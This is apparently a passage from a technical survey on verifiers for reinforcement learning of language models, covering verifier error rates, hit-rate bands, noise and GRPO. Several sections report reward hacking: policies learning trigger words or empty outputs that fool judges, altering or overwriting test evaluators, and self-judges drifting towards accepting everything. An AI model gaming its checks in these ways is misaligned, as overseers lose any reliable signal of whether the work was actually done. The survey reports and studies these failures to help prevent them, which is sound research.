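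The gap also tends to shrink as the generator gets stronger, partly because there is less room for improvement and partly because the generator's mistakes are harder to spot. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 models as both generators and verifiers. When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics answers, it rejected 68% of the wrong ones from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of the wrong ones from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made obvious slips, while strong ones made an early error and then reasoned consistently from it.

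### What later measurements changed

Newer models complicate the link between size and self-improvement. Lu and colleagues measured the verifier gain of 37 models, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's accuracy. Models with heavy reasoning training, such as Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 family, gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, while the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gained more. The newer models were most useful when they judged answers from a different model family.

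Lu and colleagues suspect that the newer models check their answers while writing them. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older families. Counting phrases is a crude test, since a model can write "let me check" without checking anything. But if the explanation is right, a gap may be small either because a weak model can't judge its answers or because a strong model has already judged them while writing.

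Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (November 2026) reported similar evidence in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*. They had small open models write four answers to each problem, then asked a checker to choose among them. They changed only the checker, keeping the answers, prompt and selection rule the same. A stronger model beat a majority vote by 3.5 to 5.9 points across three benchmarks, while the small models checking their own answers did 2.2 to 3.3 points worse than the vote. The stronger checker had an advantage on the altered problems, because the researchers had kept only those it solved correctly, but it also gained 2.8 to 6.7 points on the unaltered ones. A majority vote is usually better than a typical single answer, so losing to it doesn't imply a negative gap in Song and colleagues' sense.

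Davidson and colleagues measured the gap for factual questions throughout training. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. After every pass through the data, they asked each model to state the facts, confirm true versions and reject false ones. Recognition improved before recall, but the training loss did not reveal this gap, as it could fall smoothly while the gap opened and closed.

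Further training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because the models' ability to state the invented facts declined faster than their ability to recognise them. When Davidson and colleagues changed the answers and trained the models on the new versions, the models stated the new answers but still confirmed the old ones too. Such a model is a poor verifier of facts that have changed since it learned them.

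Davidson and colleagues then tested commercial models on real facts that the web covers to different degrees, from share prices to lottery numbers. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time, but when checking scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If those rates applied to its own answers on every game, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. This seems to contradict the earlier result on trivia.

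The gain may be smaller than this for two reasons. First, the researchers supplied the incorrect scores, and a model may be more likely to accept its own wrong answers than someone else's. Second, an average of 50% could mean that the model gets the score right every time for half the games and never for the rest. Filtering would then achieve nothing, because no game would have both correct and wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues did not test selection among a model's own answers, so the near-zero gap that Song and colleagues found is still the more direct evidence about self-improvement on facts, although it comes from much older models.

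### Why an average says little about the hardest problems

The same uneven mixture appears in mathematics. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from MATH 27% of the time on average. If every problem had that success rate, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Ten attempts actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

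An average gap hides this too. Take a verifier that accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, whatever the problem. The formula gives:

| Hit rate | Accuracy after filtering | Gap (points) | Relative gap | Correct answers expected in 128 rollouts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 97.3% | 7.3 | 73% | 115 |
| 50% | 80% | 30 | 60% | 64 |
| 10% | 30.8% | 20.8 | 23% | 13 |
| 1% | 3.9% | 2.9 | 2.9% | 1.3 |
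| 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.03 | 0.03% | 0.01 |

A test set with equal numbers of problems at these five hit rates would have an average gap of about 12 points, nearly all of it from the first three rows. On the hardest problems, over 99.9% of the accepted answers would still be wrong. Dividing the gap by the room for improvement doesn't help, because the relative gap is also close to zero on those problems.

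When this verifier accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right go up fourfold, because $t/e = 4$. Even odds become 4 to 1, but odds of 1 to 10,000 become only 4 to 10,000, so the accepted answer is still almost certainly wrong. Agrawal and colleagues used the same ratio to calculate beforehand how reliable a checker must be before its verdict should overrule a vote. They correctly predicted that the small models would do harm by checking themselves and that the stronger checker would help.

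Real verifiers also tend to get worse as problems get harder. Zhou and colleagues sampled 64 answers per problem and found that verifiers rejected more of the correct answers on hard problems, while their ability to catch wrong ones showed no clear trend. Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared results, so they rejected correct answers when their own solutions were wrong. In the hard group, 39% of wrongful rejections involved such a mistake. With both a strong verifier (GPT-4o) and a much smaller one, the gap fell to ten points or less on the easiest and hardest problems.

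At very low hit rates, the experiment may also contain nothing to measure. At a hit rate of one in 10,000, 128 rollouts include no correct answer about 99% of the time, and an exact verifier would then reject all of them. Zhou and colleagues fall back on the generator's unfiltered accuracy in such cases. This is reasonable, but it records a gain of zero for a perfect verifier, the same as for a useless one.

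Pooling answers from different problems can produce the opposite error, an apparent gap where none exists. Suppose one problem has a hit rate of 90% and another has a hit rate of 10%, and the verifier accepts answers based on how easy the problem looks, regardless of whether they are correct. It accepts 90% of the answers to the first problem and 10% of the answers to the second. Accuracy rises from 50% among all the pooled answers to 82% among the accepted ones, although on each problem the accepted answers are no better than the rejected ones. Training that compares rollouts on the same problem would get no useful signal from this verifier.

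A milder version of this happens in practice. Iyengar examined a verifier's scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. A random correct attempt outscored a random wrong one 79% of the time across the whole set, but 75% of the time when both attempts were at the same bug.

### A procedure

A useful measurement therefore has to keep problems separate and show where the correct answers came from. It needs a few hundred problems with trusted labels, similar to the ones planned for training, and four steps:

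1. *Sample.* Draw the same number of rollouts on every problem, with the settings that training will use. Zhou and colleagues drew 64 per problem and Song and colleagues 128. At 128 rollouts each, 200 problems need 25,600 rollouts, which is as many as DeepSeek used in 50 of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps.
2. *Judge.* Run the verifier exactly as the loop will run it, without showing it the labels, and judge at least some of the answers several times.
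3. *Compare with the labels.* For each problem, work out how often the verifier accepted correct answers, how often it accepted wrong ones, and the gap.
4. *Report by hit-rate band.* Group the problems by hit rate, for example above 50%, 10–50%, 1–10% and below 1%, with a separate group for problems where no rollout was correct. Give the number of problems and of correct rollouts in each band along with the gap.

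The wording of the judging prompt can greatly affect a model's measured accuracy as a verifier. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six models judge olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. They averaged each model's accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on flawed ones. These averages ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%, but a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5.2's average by about 27 points, mainly because the model rejected correct proofs. Smaller models also changed their verdicts more often between identical runs. A gap measured with one prompt may be a poor guide to the gap in a training loop that uses another.

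Song and colleagues reported their gaps at the acceptance thresholds that worked best, which may slightly inflate the results. Choosing the threshold on one set of problems and measuring the gap on another avoids this. Song and colleagues also found that the best threshold was usually similar for small and large models on the same task, so a small model can help narrow the choice.

Using the same rollouts to assign a problem's band and measure its gap can introduce bias. A problem with a hit rate of 1% has more than a one-in-four chance of getting no correct answers in 128 rollouts, which would put it in the "never solved" group. Using half of the rollouts to assign bands and the other half to measure the gap removes most of this bias.

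It also helps to report separately on the problems that have both correct and wrong rollouts, because no filter can change the accuracy on the others. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares ways of selecting answers only on such problems, and splits those problems by whether the correct answers are in the minority. Without the second split, a method that mostly follows the majority will look good even though it does poorly when correct answers are in the minority.

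A problem with no correct rollout is best recorded as "not measured", with an upper limit on its hit rate. If none of $n$ independent rollouts is correct, the hit rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so after 128 failures it could still be as high as 2.3%. More sampling narrows the range but soon takes a lot of compute. At a hit rate of one in 10,000, collecting 50 correct answers takes about 500,000 rollouts.

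The verifier's errors on these problems can be partly measured. Wrong answers are plentiful, so it is easy to estimate how often the verifier accepts them. Its ability to recognise correct answers can be tested on solutions written by people or by a stronger model. This test is only a rough guide, because the generator's first correct solution to a hard problem may look quite different from those solutions.

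## Choosing a verifier when correct answers are rare

On a hard problem nearly every rollout is wrong, so a verifier that accepts even a small share of wrong answers can end up accepting more wrong answers than correct ones. As before, if the hit rate is $p$ and the verifier accepts correct answers with probability $t$ and wrong ones with probability $e$, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

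$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)e}.$$

A verifier with $t = 0.95$ and $e = 0.01$ is reliable at a hit rate of 30%, where about 98% of the answers it accepts are correct. At a hit rate of one in 1,000, only about 9% of the answers it accepts are correct, because out of 100,000 rollouts it accepts 95 of the 100 correct ones and 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones.

Accepting fewer wrong answers would raise this share much more than accepting the other five correct ones. For half of the accepted answers to be correct, $e$ can be no larger than about $p$. For 90% to be correct, $e$ must be about a tenth of $p$, which here means accepting only one in every 10,000 wrong answers.

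### The options

The table compares the main kinds of verifier.

| Verifier | Typical error | Main cost | How a policy can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Accepts a proof of a mistranslated theorem | Stating and proving everything formally | Proving flawed statements that are easy |
| Test suite | Accepts programs with untested faults | Writing the tests and running the programs | Writing code for the tests alone, or altering the tests |
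| Answer key | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected form | Solving each problem once | Guessing |
| Trained reward model | Varies from model to model | Labelled examples and a model call per rollout | Copying features that score well |
| Ensemble of weak verifiers | Repeats errors that its members share | Several model calls per rollout | Exploiting those shared errors |
| Majority vote | Accepts the most common mistake | Almost nothing beyond the rollouts | Giving the same answer every time |
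| The generator itself | Accepts its own plausible mistakes | Extra generation for each rollout | Becoming more lenient, or sounding convincing |

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. Proof checkers come closest to $e = 0$, but an audit of five benchmarks of formal problems produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true or impossible to prove. Trivial statements matter most when real successes are rare. If a run uses 1,000 theorems far beyond the model's ability, and ten accidentally became trivial in translation, nearly all the accepted proofs will come from those ten.

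Checkers that compare answers with a key usually err by rejecting correct answers. On mathematics problems, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86–93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accepted 35–58% of correct answers. A typical error is rejecting "0.5" because the key has "1/2".

An answer key can also accept a lucky guess, so when real solutions are rare, a correct final answer is weak evidence that the model solved the problem. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing evenly among them would be right once in 1,000 attempts. If it properly solves a problem only once in 10,000 attempts and guesses on the rest, about ten of every eleven accepted rollouts will be guesses.

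Test suites more often err by accepting wrong solutions. Measured pass@k on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell by up to 29% when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests despite being known to be wrong. Having a model write more tests may not help, because 62% of the model-written tests in one study were defective and rejected the reference solution.

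Model-based judges can make far more errors than rule-based checkers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model judging the same benchmark rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If only one in 1,000 answers were correct, about one in 400 of the answers that judge accepted would be correct. Some trained reward models are stricter. In one test, AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2% of wrong answers, but it also rejected 39% of correct ones.

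A common compromise is to check answers against a key first and have a model review the rejections. One such system, TinyV, improved accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step only 6% slower. Reviewing rejections is riskier on hard problems, where almost every rejected answer is wrong. Suppose one in 1,000 answers is correct, the key rejects 10% of correct answers, and the reviewing model accepts 1% of wrong ones. The model would then accept about 100 wrong answers for every correct one it recovered.

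Combining several weak verifiers can help if they make different mistakes. Weaver, the system in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, weights reward models and language-model judges by their estimated reliability. On college-level questions, the curve fitted to its accuracy levels off at 84% as the number of rollouts grows, compared with 72% for majority voting and 99% for pass@k. The weighting doesn't always help, since on MMLU-Pro Weaver's fitted ceiling was 69%, compared with 72% for an unweighted ensemble.

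Adding judges to an ensemble helps less with rare correct answers when the judges make the same mistakes. If nine judges each accepted 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and their errors were independent, nine acceptances would multiply the odds that an answer is correct by $4^9$, or about 262,000. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Two acceptances would multiply the odds by 16, which is far too little when only one answer in 1,000 is correct.

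### Random errors

A verifier whose accepted answers are mostly wrong can still train a model. Policy gradient methods, which include the usual forms of reinforcement learning for language models, change the probability of each rollout in proportion to its advantage. The advantage is the rollout's reward minus the average reward on that problem, which here is $pt + (1-p)e$. On average, correct and wrong rollouts have advantages of

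$$(1-p)(t-e) \qquad\text{and}\qquad -p(t-e).$$

Whenever $t$ is greater than $e$, correct answers therefore become more likely and wrong ones less likely, on average. With the verifier from the start of this section and a hit rate of one in 1,000, the average advantage is about 0.94 for a correct answer and −0.0009 for a wrong one. A wrong answer that passes becomes much more likely, but the same answer fails 99 times out of 100, and the many small decreases slightly outweigh the occasional large increase.

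This average can take a long time to emerge. In 1,000 groups of 16 rollouts, the verifier would accept a correct answer in about 15 groups and a wrong answer in about 148, so most groups with any accepted answer would push the model towards a mistake.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how such noise affects the speed of learning. In their simplest model, which has one right and one wrong way to answer, the hit rate grows over training time $s$ as

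$$\frac{dp}{ds} = \eta\,\frac{t-e}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The sign of $t-e$ determines whether the model improves. Below zero, training favours wrong answers, and at zero the model drifts.

One experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems. It randomly and independently flipped the test suite's verdicts, and averaged five runs for each setting. Accuracy on new problems was 12.8% before training.

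| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $t-e$ | Accuracy after training |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The third and fourth rows have the same $t-e$, but accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting correct ones. Based on the formula, the likely reason is that false acceptances increase $\sigma$ when most answers are wrong, which slows learning. At a hit rate of one in 1,000, rejecting half of the correct answers would slow learning by a factor of about 1.4. A verifier with $t = 0.95$ and $e = 0.01$ looks better but would slow it by a factor of about 3.5. When successes are rare, it is usually worth losing some correct answers to keep wrong ones out.

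Rad and colleagues conclude that random noise affects how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, provided that $t$ exceeds $e$. Their theory predicts this only for training without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The experiments also stopped after 1,410 steps, too early to tell whether the noisy runs would catch up.

The effect of verifier errors also depends on how they cluster. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on simple Python problems and sometimes flipped every verdict in a group. Flipping 20% of groups lowered the score by less than one percentage point, and flipping 30% lowered it by about two, though with so few runs the true losses could be a few points larger. Flipping 10% of individual rollout verdicts or test results had a larger effect, lowering the best score from 0.900 to about 0.86.

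Flipping every verdict in a group reverses the group's effect on the model. If this happens to 20% of groups, they cancel out another 20%, leaving 60% of the original signal. But this tolerance doesn't carry over to problems that the model never solves. Flipping a group of all zeros produces a group of all ones, which has no effect because the rollouts still don't differ in reward. Flipping individual verdicts, however, would reward particular wrong answers.

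Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language-model judges. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge led to a best score of 0.871, compared with 0.704 for a 4-billion-parameter judge. These were single runs, but they suggest that real judges can be more harmful than moderate random noise.

### Errors a policy can repeat

Real verifiers tend to repeat the same mistake on the same kind of answer. Suppose all the false acceptances of the verifier with $e = 0.01$ come from one wrong answer, which the model gives 1% of the time and the verifier always accepts. Before training, $t$ and $e$ are the same as with random errors. A loop then trains the model to reproduce the accepted answers exactly.

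With random errors, the hit rate would rise from 0.1% to 9% after one round and 90% after two. With the repeatable error, it would also rise to 9% in the first round, but the other 91% of answers would be the wrong answer that the verifier always accepts. The second round would bring no improvement, because the verifier accepts correct answers only 95% of the time. The false acceptance rate would have risen from 1% to 100% even though the verifier had not changed.

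Reward hacking can start this way even when a verifier looks accurate. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Egashira and colleagues, who added deliberate faults to an arithmetic checker. When the word "python" was enough to earn the reward, the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. A fault triggered by opening with "Certainly" left accuracy at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how often the model used the trigger at first and how much it gained from it.

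Models also find such triggers without anyone planting them. In one run with a language-model judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became only "Thought Process:". Another judge accepted empty outputs, and training collapsed in five of ten runs on competition mathematics. Researchers then fine-tuned that judge on the triggers they had found, which prevented the collapses, but a new search found other triggers that fooled it 9–31% of the time.

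When correct answers are rare, a policy is more likely to learn to hack its verifier because it earns less legitimate reward. In one study, a model could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. Its first attempts to do so failed and it went back to solving problems, but it later succeeded, most readily when legitimate reward was scarce. Phi-4-mini eventually hacked in 99.9% of rollouts and solved 1.2% of new problems. Penalising rollouts in which the model's internal activations resembled a known shortcut reduced hacking to 24.9% and raised accuracy to 12.0%.

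Wrong answer keys cause a milder version of this problem. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined a dataset that earlier researchers had used to argue that models can learn from entirely wrong keys. At least 16% of its "wrong" answers were correct. After removing these, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest, all of which were mistakes the model itself had made. The model's accuracy was 8–10 percentage points lower than with correct keys, and no better than when they rewarded it only for putting its answer in a box.

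They found similar damage from ordinary human errors. In a sample of 600 database questions, 372 had faulty reference answers, and training on the uncorrected sample lowered accuracy by 5–12%. Several methods designed to cope with noise did not clearly help on the mathematics data. The methods that correct for known error rates assume random errors, but a wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time.

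Random errors partly cancel out over many rollouts, while repeatable errors accumulate, which helps reconcile Zhu and Kang's results with the more optimistic ones. Gupta and Joshi reach the same conclusion across the literature, but 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used Qwen models, so the exact tolerances may not apply to other models.

A team can look for the verifier's repeatable errors by reading the answers it accepts on the hardest problems, both before and during training. When correct answers are rare, there are few accepted answers to read, and they include every wrong answer that training would reinforce. A random sample of rollouts would consist almost entirely of wrong answers that the verifier had correctly rejected.

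### Models that judge their own answers

Majority voting takes the least compute of any way to train without labels, but it can fail even on easy problems. In the earlier 17 × 24 example, it would reward the three rollouts that made the same mistake instead of the two that were correct. Voting works only if the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one, which is unlikely at a very low hit rate unless the wrong answers are widely scattered.

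*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) tested the limits of voting as a training reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions per problem and was rewarded for those that agreed with the most common answer. At first, accuracy on new problems rose about as fast as it did in training with an answer key. On the hardest of three training sets, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training with a key eventually reached, and then collapsed.

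After the collapse, the model wrote near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. This earned the highest possible reward because all 32 rollouts agreed. A small set of labelled problems can show when to stop training, but the vote still doesn't measure correctness. The early gains also call for some caution, since Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model of the same name gained 21 points on MATH-500 from random rewards.

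Training can also collapse when the model acts as an explicit judge of its own responses. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow instructions such as using a particular format or avoiding certain words. The same model judged whether each response met the requirements, so training could raise the reward either by improving the responses or by making the judge more lenient. Accuracy on new instructions fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 steps as the judge moved towards accepting every response.

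Freezing the judge closes the second route but doesn't improve a weak judge. When Dash and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model, accuracy stayed at 73.8% after 200 steps. With the same checklists, which gave partial credit for incomplete responses, judges with 20 and 120 billion parameters raised it to 82.4% and 84.0%. Dash and colleagues also stabilised the self-judging version by training the judge on labelled examples and penalising excessive approval. This prevented the collapse but raised accuracy only slightly, to 77.0% after 100 steps.

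Even advanced models often struggle to assess their own rollouts without the correct answer, according to Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a 560-billion-parameter reasoning model. Meituan therefore trains the model to verify its rollouts whenever its progress as a generator stalls, and reports that this speeds up training.

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained some Qwen2.5 models only to solve mathematics problems and others only to judge whether their own solutions were correct. Both kinds of training used an answer key. Training the smallest model to solve problems left its accuracy at judging another model's solutions almost unchanged, at 46%, while training it to judge raised that accuracy to 62%.

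Learning to judge also improved problem-solving about as much as training on problem-solving did. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 38.4% across six benchmarks after training as a judge and 38.9% after training as a solver. Its solutions were about a quarter as long after training as a judge, which could save a lot of compute. The method still needs correct answers, because Chen and colleagues discarded every problem on which all the rollouts were wrong.

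### Training a verifier to find mistakes

An answer key can show that a solution is wrong without showing where it went wrong. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) trained a verifier to find the mistake. They gave one copy of Qwen3-8B a flawed attempt and a reference solution, which made the error easier to spot. They then trained a second copy, which saw only the attempt, to give the same feedback as the first, and also rewarded it for correct verdicts. After training, the second copy could check attempts without reference solutions.

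The generator then wrote an attempt and, if the verifier rejected it, used the verifier's feedback to write another, for up to 20 rounds. Wu and Raghunathan tested this on science problems that Qwen3-8B had failed on every initial attempt. In the main test, accuracy was 1.5% without a verifier, 2.1% with an untrained one and 21.0% with the trained one. On problems the model had solved less than 20% of the time, the trained verifier raised accuracy from 11.5% to 42.4%.

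The 21.0% is the accuracy of the whole process, so it isn't directly comparable to the hit rate of a single rollout. But extra attempts alone can't explain it, since the untrained verifier had the same number of rounds. The scores that verifier gave kept rising while accuracy stayed flat. In a separate test on mathematics problems, Wu and Raghunathan supplied perfect verdicts and changed only the written feedback. Feedback from the untrained verifier added 5.2 points over only saying that the solution was wrong, and training the verifier added another 3.2.

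Wu and Raghunathan also used the verifier to train the generator, which they call verifier-in-the-loop training. The generator revises its work in response to feedback, but its reward still depends on whether the final answer matches the key, so a verifier that gives bad advice can waste attempts but can't directly reward a wrong answer. They started with a generator that ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped improving. Its accuracy on the first attempt, with no verifier present, rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest mathematics problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the easier group. Continuing ordinary reinforcement learning brought no gain.

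Much of this improvement came from practising revision. Across both groups of problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8% when the generator used its own untrained feedback, and to 31.2% with the trained verifier. The trained verifier helped more after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy was 43.3% with it and 39.4% with the generator's own feedback. So a team without reference solutions might still get most of the first-attempt benefit if it has an answer key for the reward.

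### Tasks without a correct answer

Stories have no reference answer to check against, but a model may still be able to pick out the better ones it writes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* tests this before training with a best-of-N experiment. The model writes N stories for a prompt, compares every pair and selects the story that wins most often. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, then judges the selected stories against the model's ordinary ones. Qwen3-4B's selections won more than half the time even when it chose between two stories, and the advantage grew with N. The 8-billion-parameter version had a larger advantage throughout.

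The researchers scored stories against a fixed rubric, a list of criteria such as plot and character, and trained on the scores. The scores rose almost to their maximum, but the stories stopped improving. They became more repetitive, and some included stray words in other languages. When the researchers trained on a single criterion, stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

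Rubric Curriculum RL changes the reward in two ways. First, a frozen copy of the starting model compares rollouts in pairs, and each rollout's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. These comparisons can still distinguish between stories that would all score nine out of ten. Second, training begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest, so the target changes before the policy has fully exploited it.

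Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories from the trained and original versions of Qwen3-4B, and they preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. This is good evidence of improvement over the starting model, but the annotators did not compare the method with fixed-rubric training. GPT-5.2 judged that comparison and rated the new method's stories better 71.4% of the time.

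How much each change helped depended on the task. On FictionBench, a writing benchmark, the full method won 73.9% of comparisons with the original model. Pairwise judging alone won 69.6%, and staged criteria alone won only 55.7%. On health questions, staged criteria with ordinary scores improved results by 13.4%, close to the full method's 14.6%. The researchers suggest that health criteria, such as whether a response lists all the side effects, are easier to score individually.

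Pairwise judging requires many judgements. Eight rollouts form 28 pairs, so 13 criteria require 364 judgements per prompt, and 16 rollouts would require 1,560. A tournament would reduce the number. A harder problem is that some rollout usually wins, even if they are all bad. That may be acceptable for stories, where reinforcing the best of eight weak drafts still improves the model. On a mathematics problem with eight wrong solutions, it would reinforce whichever one the judge ranked highest.

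## Turning checked answers into a better generator

A verifier's scores improve the generator only when training uses them to change the generator's parameters. The simplest method is to train the generator to imitate the accepted answers. Training can also maximise reward directly, with a penalty for moving too far from the old model. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, compares each rollout with the others on the same problem. The formulas below are for an exact verifier unless noted otherwise.

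### Fine-tuning on accepted answers

After the verifier has scored the rollouts $y_1, \dots, y_n$, this method looks for the parameters $\theta$ that maximise

$$\sum_{i\,:\,y_i \text{ accepted}} \log \pi_\theta(y_i).$$

This is the pretraining objective applied to the model's own successes. With unlimited rollouts and a perfectly flexible model, the result would be

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \begin{cases}\pi_{\text{old}}(y)/p & \text{if } y \text{ is correct,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

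where $p$ is the old hit rate. Correct rollouts keep their relative probabilities. Suppose that, on 17 × 24, the model adds 340 and 68 in 15% of its rollouts and subtracts 17 from 425 in another 10%. After ideal training, it would use the first route 60% of the time and the second 40%.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, of all the models that are always correct, this one is the closest to the old model. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

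$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)},$$

which is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the new model concentrates on texts that the old one rarely wrote.

This kind of fine-tuning doesn't use wrong answers, and most of its data comes from easy problems. With 32 rollouts per problem, a problem the model solves 75% of the time contributes about 24 examples, while one it solves 3% of the time contributes about one. ReST-EM limits this imbalance by keeping at most ten solutions per problem.

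### Maximising reward with a penalty

A second method chooses the policy that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) \;-\; \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}),$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. The probabilities must add up to one, so the derivation adds a multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

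$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the odds of a correct answer go up by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. The table shows the best policy's hit rate at three penalty strengths.

| Old hit rate | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
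|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 47.5% | 98.0% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60.0% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 1.5% | 68.8% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches the filtered model from the previous method. At exactly zero, the objective no longer has a unique solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that every policy that is always correct then gets the same score, so a model that writes one memorised solution every time scores the same as one that can use several methods.

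The last row of the table is the same for every algorithm. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that when the hit rate is exactly 0 or 1, the starting model is already optimal under this objective. At a hit rate of 0.01%, a much better policy does exist, but training can move towards it only after sampling a correct answer.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

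GRPO first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a 7-billion-parameter model to do mathematics. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the reward a rollout should expect. GRPO saves that memory and computation by using the average reward of the group instead. One step works as follows:

1. The current policy writes a group of $G$ rollouts on a problem, and the verifier gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
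2. Each rollout gets an advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$, where the mean and standard deviation come from the group's rewards.
3. Training raises the probability of every token in rollouts with positive advantages and lowers it in rollouts with negative ones.

Take a group of eight with two correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$, so the advantages are

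$$\frac{1-0.25}{0.433} \approx +1.73 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0-0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58.$$

The two positive and six negative advantages add up to zero. (Software that divides by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation gives +1.62 and −0.54.) Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so training on a correct rollout also reinforces any false start in it.

The full objective adds two restraints. For each token, let $\rho$ be its probability under the policy being trained divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the rollout. GRPO maximises the average over tokens and rollouts of

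$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta\,\text{KL}.$$

Clipping removes any incentive to change a token's probability by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ based on one batch of rollouts. The KL term again penalizes divergence from a frozen reference model. Many implementations leave it out, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025). *DAPO* (2025), a widely used open training recipe from a team led by ByteDance, omits it because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its starting point.

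Clipping especially limits how fast rare tokens can become more likely. With the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 in one batch, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. At that rate, a token would need at least 22 batches to go from 1% to 50%. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 0.28, which cuts the minimum to about 16 batches.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how strongly a group moves the model when there is no clipping or KL term. If $k$ of the $G$ rollouts are correct, the update is exactly

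$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

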